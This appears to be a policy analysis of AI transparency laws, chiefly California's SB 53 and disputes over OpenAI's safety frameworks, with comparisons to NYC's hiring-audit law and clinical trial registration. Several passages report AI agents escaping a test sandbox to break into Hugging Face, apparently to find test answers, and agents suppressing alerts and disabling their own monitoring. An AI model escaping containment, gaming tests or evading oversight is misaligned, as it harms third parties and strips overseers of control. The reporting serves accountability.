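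The index has put some pressure on companies. In an earlier study, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did it. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed their security measures, some of them because the researchers asked. But companies can decline to take part, and the share that agreed to write a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

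Customers may also have influenced the scores. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which tend to ask more questions about a product than consumers do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39.

The latest edition, from 2025, came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made companies more open. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed what 13 organisations published about the effects of their models after release. It found uneven progress and noted that developers increasingly share information privately.

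### Late and missing system cards

A document can't influence people's first decisions about a model if it comes out weeks after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and told TechCrunch it did so because the release was experimental. A short card followed about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

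The criticism came mostly from experts and politicians. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who work on safety, publicly objected to how xAI launched Grok 4. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Neither xAI nor Google withdrew its model.

The criticism may have affected later launches. xAI published model cards at or close to launch for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November. Timing seems to have improved before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law could have influenced the November cards, because California's governor signed it on 29 September, but it can't easily explain the Grok 4 Fast card, which came out ten days earlier.

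Critics have accused some developers of breaking SB 53 outright, but the law also leaves room for argument about which updates count as a new or substantially modified model. Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

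Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that its journalists asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the journalists asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. The journalists got an assurance from Google, but outsiders can't check it as they could check published results.

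These few well-known cases can't establish whether timing has improved across the industry. That would require counting the days between launch and system card for every major model before and after January 2026.

The content of safety frameworks has changed more clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Google also added harmful manipulation to its framework, which matches one of the risks in the EU's code. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the code, see this addition as a sign of the code's influence. In both cases, a legal deadline explains the change at least as well as pressure from readers.

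### Whether readers can compare AI documents

Investors could use the mining figures to compare two companies in a few minutes because a citation means roughly the same thing at every mine. Government inspectors write citations under one set of rules, and owners have to report every serious one, even if it is too small to affect their profits.

System cards are much harder to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests, scale and level of detail. If one company's card rates a model's hacking ability as "low" and another's rates it as "medium", the second model may be more dangerous, or its developer may have tested it harder. In 2025 only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a good score could partly reflect memorized answers.

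SB 53 does little about this, because it prescribes no measurements. A standard form may not be enough either. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and provides a template for them. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded most summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Developers had filled in the form without giving enough detail for anyone to act on.

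California's anonymised totals of safety incidents won't lead customers to avoid particular companies, because the totals don't show which companies had the incidents. Share prices also put less pressure on at least some AI developers than they did on mining companies, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when Wan and colleagues compiled their index.

A regulator could make comparison easier by having an outside body run the same test of dangerous biological knowledge on every frontier model and publish the scores by company. Safety staff could then point to a rival's better result, as factory managers seem to have done with emissions. But developers might train their models to do well on that test without making them safer, much as surgeons protected their scores by turning patients away. Mine owners had less opportunity to improve their records without improving safety,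 because government inspectors wrote the citations and visited every underground mine at least four times a year.

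## California's first year of binding AI companies to their own safety rules

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has made large AI developers' safety frameworks legally binding. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, whereas critics can embarrass it but can't make it comply. Most of the public disputes in the first year involved OpenAI, which may not be typical of the industry, but they still show a good deal about what the duty covers and misses.

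### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model whose hacking ability OpenAI treated as "High" under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of ability at that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

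Within days, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop a model with this rating from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

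OpenAI had already addressed this in a note in the system card, which said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and might lead readers to think any internal use of a High model required these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, or working independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

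Other parts of the same system card make this defence less reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It judged from this weaker evidence that the model lacked such autonomy, although it had assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability when it could not rule that out. The company also wrote that its monitoring of models used by its own staff, which reviewed the models' activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework was right, OpenAI probably had not met the requirement.

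Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

One problem with letting companies write their own rules, as the dispute shows, is that they are also the first to interpret them. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not require them to treat safety frameworks that way. Judges may also hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning is unclear, so vague wording could protect the company that chose it.

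OpenAI's note is nevertheless a small sign that the framework mattered. Someone at the company had compared the release with the framework and noticed a problem before the complaint became public. The legal duty may have prompted that check, though a careful employee might have made it anyway. OpenAI responded by explaining what it had meant and saying it was speeding up work on internal monitoring and safeguards, but it released the model without the disputed safeguards.

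### Risk tiers that the system cards left out

In May OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For all but manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability.

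The Midas Project complained again in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for its three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". The company again said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law.

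The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because OpenAI defines Tier 2 in almost the same words as "High" in the older framework. The gap is more serious for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, although it covers one part of it, a model's ability to improve itself.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it promised. It wrote that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI can therefore reasonably argue that it did not break a promise to publish them.

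Two other statements in the framework are harder to reconcile with the system cards. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Readers should therefore have been able to find a summary if OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control, and if it had not, its description of its own practice was inaccurate. Some relevant tests may appear in the card under another heading, and a regulator could settle this by asking for the records.

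Keeping two frameworks also makes it less clear which promises the law enforces. OpenAI says its older framework may go beyond legal requirements, and Anthropic has a compliance framework for regulators alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could use cautious wording in the document it designates under SB 53 and keep its more ambitious promises in the other, so that the law would mainly enforce the promises that are easiest to keep.

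### An intrusion by models that nobody had released

In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports about 700. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

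OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

Constantin, citing Politico, reports that none of this triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. The July attack caused no death, injury or catastrophe. The law's clause on models that deceive their developer applies only when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers the attack.

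The July attack made the February dispute look more important, because the dispute was about safeguards for models with strong hacking abilities inside the company, which is where the danger came from in July. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) after the attack doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented those safeguards. But nobody has shown that the safeguards the Midas Project wanted in February would have stopped the agents in July.

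In the May framework's list of security measures, OpenAI also wrote that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments) and restricts their outgoing connections by default. It is debatable whether the escape broke that commitment, since OpenAI did use a sandbox, though a flawed one. A promise that no model under test would reach the internet without approval would have been much easier to enforce. But SB 53 doesn't require such a promise, and a company that made one would take on more legal risk than a competitor that didn't.

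### Why a report at release can come too late

By the time a transparency report is due, a developer's staff may have been testing and using the model for months. If a company lets its engineers use a model from March and releases it in June, the June report could be accurate and complete but still come too late to protect anyone from an attack in April.

A model may also be more dangerous during testing than after release. Testers often switch off a model's usual restrictions to learn what it can do without them. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI protects its public models but deliberately omits or removes those protections during experiments. If so, a report written for the public would describe a safer version of the model than the one that escaped.

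Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the state receives confidential quarterly summaries.

Both duties have limits. OpenAI wrote that its framework applies to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. Quarterly summaries are too slow to help with an attack that begins and ends within three days. They also cover only catastrophic risks, so a company could leave out an intrusion it judged less serious. It is also unclear whether testing an unfinished model counts as "internal use".

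OpenAI tightened its testing after July, but the risk remained. In October, the company reported that AI agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable their own monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their security throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had lobbied against the year before.

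The company proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover agents that attacked only their developer's own systems, although California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to its critical systems. The proposed security rules might help prevent such attacks, but the state might not hear about those that still happened.

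OpenAI may have had several motives for requesting the amendment. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could hinder OpenAI's competitors, and that asking for them could help the company show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. These possible motives don't make the amendment a bad idea, but the request is weak evidence that a year of writing documents had changed the company's outlook, because the attack is a simpler explanation.

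The same problem arises with OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of a new Astra model. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that, in OpenAI's words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Supporters of documentation hope for this kind of change, but OpenAI made the decision about two months after the Hugging Face attack and during a state investigation of the attack. No public evidence links the decision to SB 53, and the company had ample reason to be careful without the law.

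### What California sued over

Soon after the attack, several state attorneys general warned OpenAI in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws.

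On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. The caption of the complaint cites two older parts of California law, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision. It does not cite SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under it. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets prosecutors use it against a company that has broken another statute.

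Bonta's case relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements misled customers and the public, and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A safety promise can therefore become evidence of deception under a law that long predates SB 53, even if the promise is outside the document that a company designates as its legal framework, so splitting commitments between two documents may protect a company less than it hopes.

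The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, whereas Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Suing under the older laws also avoids the question of whether SB 53, which mainly addresses catastrophic risk and release, covers an attack during testing. These advantages probably influenced Bonta's choice.

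OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Many of the 80 may have been minor. But if none met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, California's first annual total, due from January 2027, could omit them all.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying little beyond blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. Its spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

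### How companies rewrite their promises

A duty to follow a framework constrains a company less if the company can easily weaken the framework. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a change, so a company could relax a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and wait up to a month to tell the public.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how openly companies make such changes. Zhu collected the frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. A commitment was any statement that the company would follow some practice, whether it used "must" or "may" or described what the company does. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold or strength of obligation, who was responsible, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a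 result.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu classified a change as announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, as partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment or the general topic but not what had happened to the commitment, and as silent otherwise.

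In the eight pairs where the company had published an account, companies fully announced 36 per cent of the material changes, partially announced 34 per cent and did not mention 30 per cent. Zhu's headline figure of 64 per cent combines the last two groups, so it does not mean that companies hid nearly two thirds of their material changes. The other four pairs, all from xAI, had no published account. Counting their changes as unannounced would raise the headline figure to about 71 per cent.

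| Type of change, in the eight pairs with an account | Number | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| New commitment | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| All material changes | 392 | 252 (64%) |

In seven of the eight pairs, companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by whether a model could substantially accelerate AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the doubling and the dates, and compared progress with "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, since the people who write these announcements may simply be more eager to talk about what they have added.

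Across all 12 pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. Zhu classed a change as a weakening even if it loosened one part of a commitment while tightening another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls to 70 per cent. The 75 per cent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them lowers it to about 48 per cent of all material changes. Counting commitments can't show whether a framework became weaker overall, because losing one firm threshold might matter more than gaining ten commitments to hold meetings.

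The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped Zhu with the first round, and Claude models also did all the independent checks. No second person coded the documents, some of which were Anthropic's own. Two other versions of Claude agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. In the sample they checked, though, their codes would have lowered the main rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The pattern is probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

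SB 53 has not obviously made companies more open about their revisions. Companies did not fully announce 60 per cent of changes in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. This small rise is very weak evidence about the law's effect because there are so few pairs and they come from different companies. Any lack of improvement could be due to the law's wording, which lets a company justify a revision without listing everything it changed.

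Zhu recommends that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy for many of its revisions. For one revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two. But Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes to that document against the old text.

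### What a million dollars is worth

SB 53 counts a company as a large developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company just over that threshold brings in that much revenue in about 17½ hours. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion does so in 53 minutes.

Suppose the smaller company expects a new model to bring in a fifth of its revenue, or about $274,000 a day. Delaying the launch by four days to add a promised safeguard would cost the company more than the maximum penalty of $1 million for releasing the model without it. If there were only a 10 per cent chance of that penalty, the expected cost would be $100,000, about what the company would lose by waiting nine hours.

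The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, the maximum is $3 million if each of the three releases is one violation, and $12 million if each of the four risk categories counts separately for each release. The company would also pay legal fees and might lose customers.

The Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller penalty, $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total can be far larger. If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, for roughly 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false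 advertising. A company with hundreds of millions of users might therefore worry more about a misleading safety claim under the old law than about breaking its framework under the new one.

SB 53's penalty may also be large enough to lead companies to weaken their written safety commitments but too small to change how they release models. A company loses almost nothing by softening a sentence in its framework compared with delaying a launch, so even a small fine could make the softer wording worthwhile.

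### The case that the law has helped

SB 53 has clearly led companies to write commitments they would probably not have written otherwise. OpenAI says it designed its May framework to meet the requirements of frontier AI laws. In it, the company commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and taking material changes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's compliance framework closely follows SB 53's wording on revisions and adds a promise to keep a list of changes. The EU's code also contributed, because OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy that as well.

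These texts make it easier for critics to say what counts as a violation, even if the law requires little. Before 2026, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise. Now it can argue that a particular release broke the law, and the company has to defend its reading of a specific clause. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thinks the law requires very little, since a company may choose almost any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

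The law also created new ways to report safety concerns to people who can act on them. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and SB 53 protects those employees from retaliation. These channels could be more valuable than the published frameworks, because employees may know about a missing safeguard long before outsiders do. It is hard to tell how much people have used the channels because the reports are confidential.

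Singer and colleagues see SB 53, with the evidence it produces, as a first step out of a dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues point out that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and argue that California now needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. (Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, which gives them expertise and also an interest in how the law develops.)

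The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in the law, and a company that had opposed SB 53 then asked the state to fill it. But the most useful evidence came from outside the documents the law requires. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the attorney general's investigation revealed the 80 losses of control.

Investigations need people who understand the technology. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. With that expertise, the state could ask OpenAI for its loss-of-control assessments of Astra and judge whether they match what the company says it does.

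## How many firms comply when few are checked

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias before they use it. California can monitor its few large AI developers individually, but New York City has thousands of employers, any of which might be using AI to screen job applicants. Researchers and state auditors have studied the law unusually closely, and their work provides some of the best evidence on how many firms produce a required AI document when officials rarely check.

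### What the audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

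The auditor works out how often the tool advances applicants of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool advances 40 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group.

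Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool unchanged. Federal and state discrimination laws still apply, but someone would have to bring a case under them.

The calculation can also miss how employers use a tool. If the software gives each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could have a good ratio on this measure and still interview almost nobody from one group.

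### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required audit reports and notices to candidates in October and November 2023. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two recruitment sites. They covered 391 employers, drawn mostly from those that had hired Cornell graduates. After checking the findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

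The result was much the same among the 267 of the 391 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices. The documents were also hard to find. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and some employers had put the audit in a website footer or among unrelated legal disclaimers.

Some of the 95 per cent of employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, because its recruiters give the scores more weight. Each employer judges for itself whether the rules cover its tool, and outsiders can't see how its recruiters make decisions.

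An employer with no visible report might therefore not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might never have heard of the law. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and either kept the results private or posted them where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean that 45 per cent of covered employers had complied if the law covered 40 of the 391, but only 6 per cent if it covered 300.

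Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists for *Auditing Work*, and those who knew how the city had drafted the rules said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of what the law covered. Civil society groups had warned that a narrower definition would let employers declare themselves exempt.

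The fines give employers little reason to read the definition cautiously. They run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year could cost at most $547,500. If an employer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of paying that, the expected cost is $5,475. Publishing a poor ratio could cost more, because a rejected applicant might use it in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not determine why. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

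### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit report they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

That result is compatible with the Cornell study's, although it sounds much worse. Only nine of the 386 published ratios in the Cornell study fell below 0.8, but the 386 came from just 13 reports, so the nine low ratios could have affected as many as nine reports. A low ratio is also weaker evidence when the group is small, since a few applicants either way can change it a lot.

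Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advanced 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 360 ÷ 1,200, or 30 per cent, and their ratio to 0.75.

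Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but readers of an audit can't tell how far the true ratio is from the published one.

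Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer lacks enough records, and one audit used randomly generated scores. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if few or none of the applicants were its own. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted what looked like the same results.

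Pooling data across jobs can also hide discrimination. Suppose a tool advances 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but in the pooled data both groups advance at 30 per cent and the ratio is 1. A Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, according to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

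The rules permit several of these weaknesses. Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, who complained that vendors resisted handing over data and that the city gave little guidance on choosing a sample. One said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others reported practices that the rules prohibit, such as guessing applicants' race from their names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men.

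Employers did not reliably repeat the audit each year either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

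The 17 are potential problems that nobody has fully investigated, and one company may account for several. But the 32 companies were probably among the more compliant employers in the city. All of them had published an audit, since DCWP took their names from the lists that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison also leaves out employers that should have published an audit and did not, and failing to publish may be the more common violation.

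DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received few, partly because complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.) Even if the helpline worked, applicants would need to know that a tool had assessed them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have told them.

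Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and was taking an "education-first approach". The Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise, when judging possible violations.

In its response, DCWP denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly audits and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

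Enforcement of Local Law 144 may soon change. Sam Levine became commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases from his first few months over delivery workers' pay and illegal job-placement fees, but none over hiring software. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and no fine under it has come to light since.

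### Whether anyone changed a tool

The clearest change in the Cornell study came from an employer that did not publish an audit. It told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider whether they need the software at all.

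An employer that dropped its hiring software changed its behavior, but it may not have reduced discrimination. It presumably went back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software. Nobody has to audit the recruiters, so applicants can't compare the two.

The evidence of change inside other companies is weaker. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to take a wider interest in using AI responsibly, and one said the audit gave staff a single document they could use to discuss the system. Another described clients who were reluctant to share data but gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. However, several auditors also sold advice on reducing bias, which gave them a commercial interest in describing the law as an opportunity, and none of these accounts includes an example of a tool that became fairer.

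The published audits also do not show whether vendors improved their software. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but the reports often did not include a version number or anything else that would show whether the tool had changed. A ratio could have risen because the vendor retrained the model, different people applied, or the auditor chose different data. An improvement would have been almost impossible to detect, so the lack of evidence for one is not strong evidence that no vendor improved its software.

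### Trial registration and the journals

Medical research is a useful comparison because many clinical trials are subject to two duties, and compliance with them has differed. Researchers must register a trial's plan on a public website near the start, and for many trials they must later report the results there.

Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their main result after seeing the data. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the researchers have to name one primary outcome in advance, the chance that it looks significant is 5 per cent.

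The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it until a group of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The policy took effect in 2005. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of registered trials rose 73 per cent in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The journals enforced the policy without fines or inspectors, by requiring a registration number from researchers who wanted to publish.

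Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

Registration is a plausible cause of the fall. All 25 later trials were registered, and 12 of them found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease, which researchers might once have presented as the main result. But the earlier trials were unregistered, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000, such as improvements in ordinary treatment for heart disease, which make it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. The journals' policy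 can't explain the whole fall either, because it came five years after the split at 2000.

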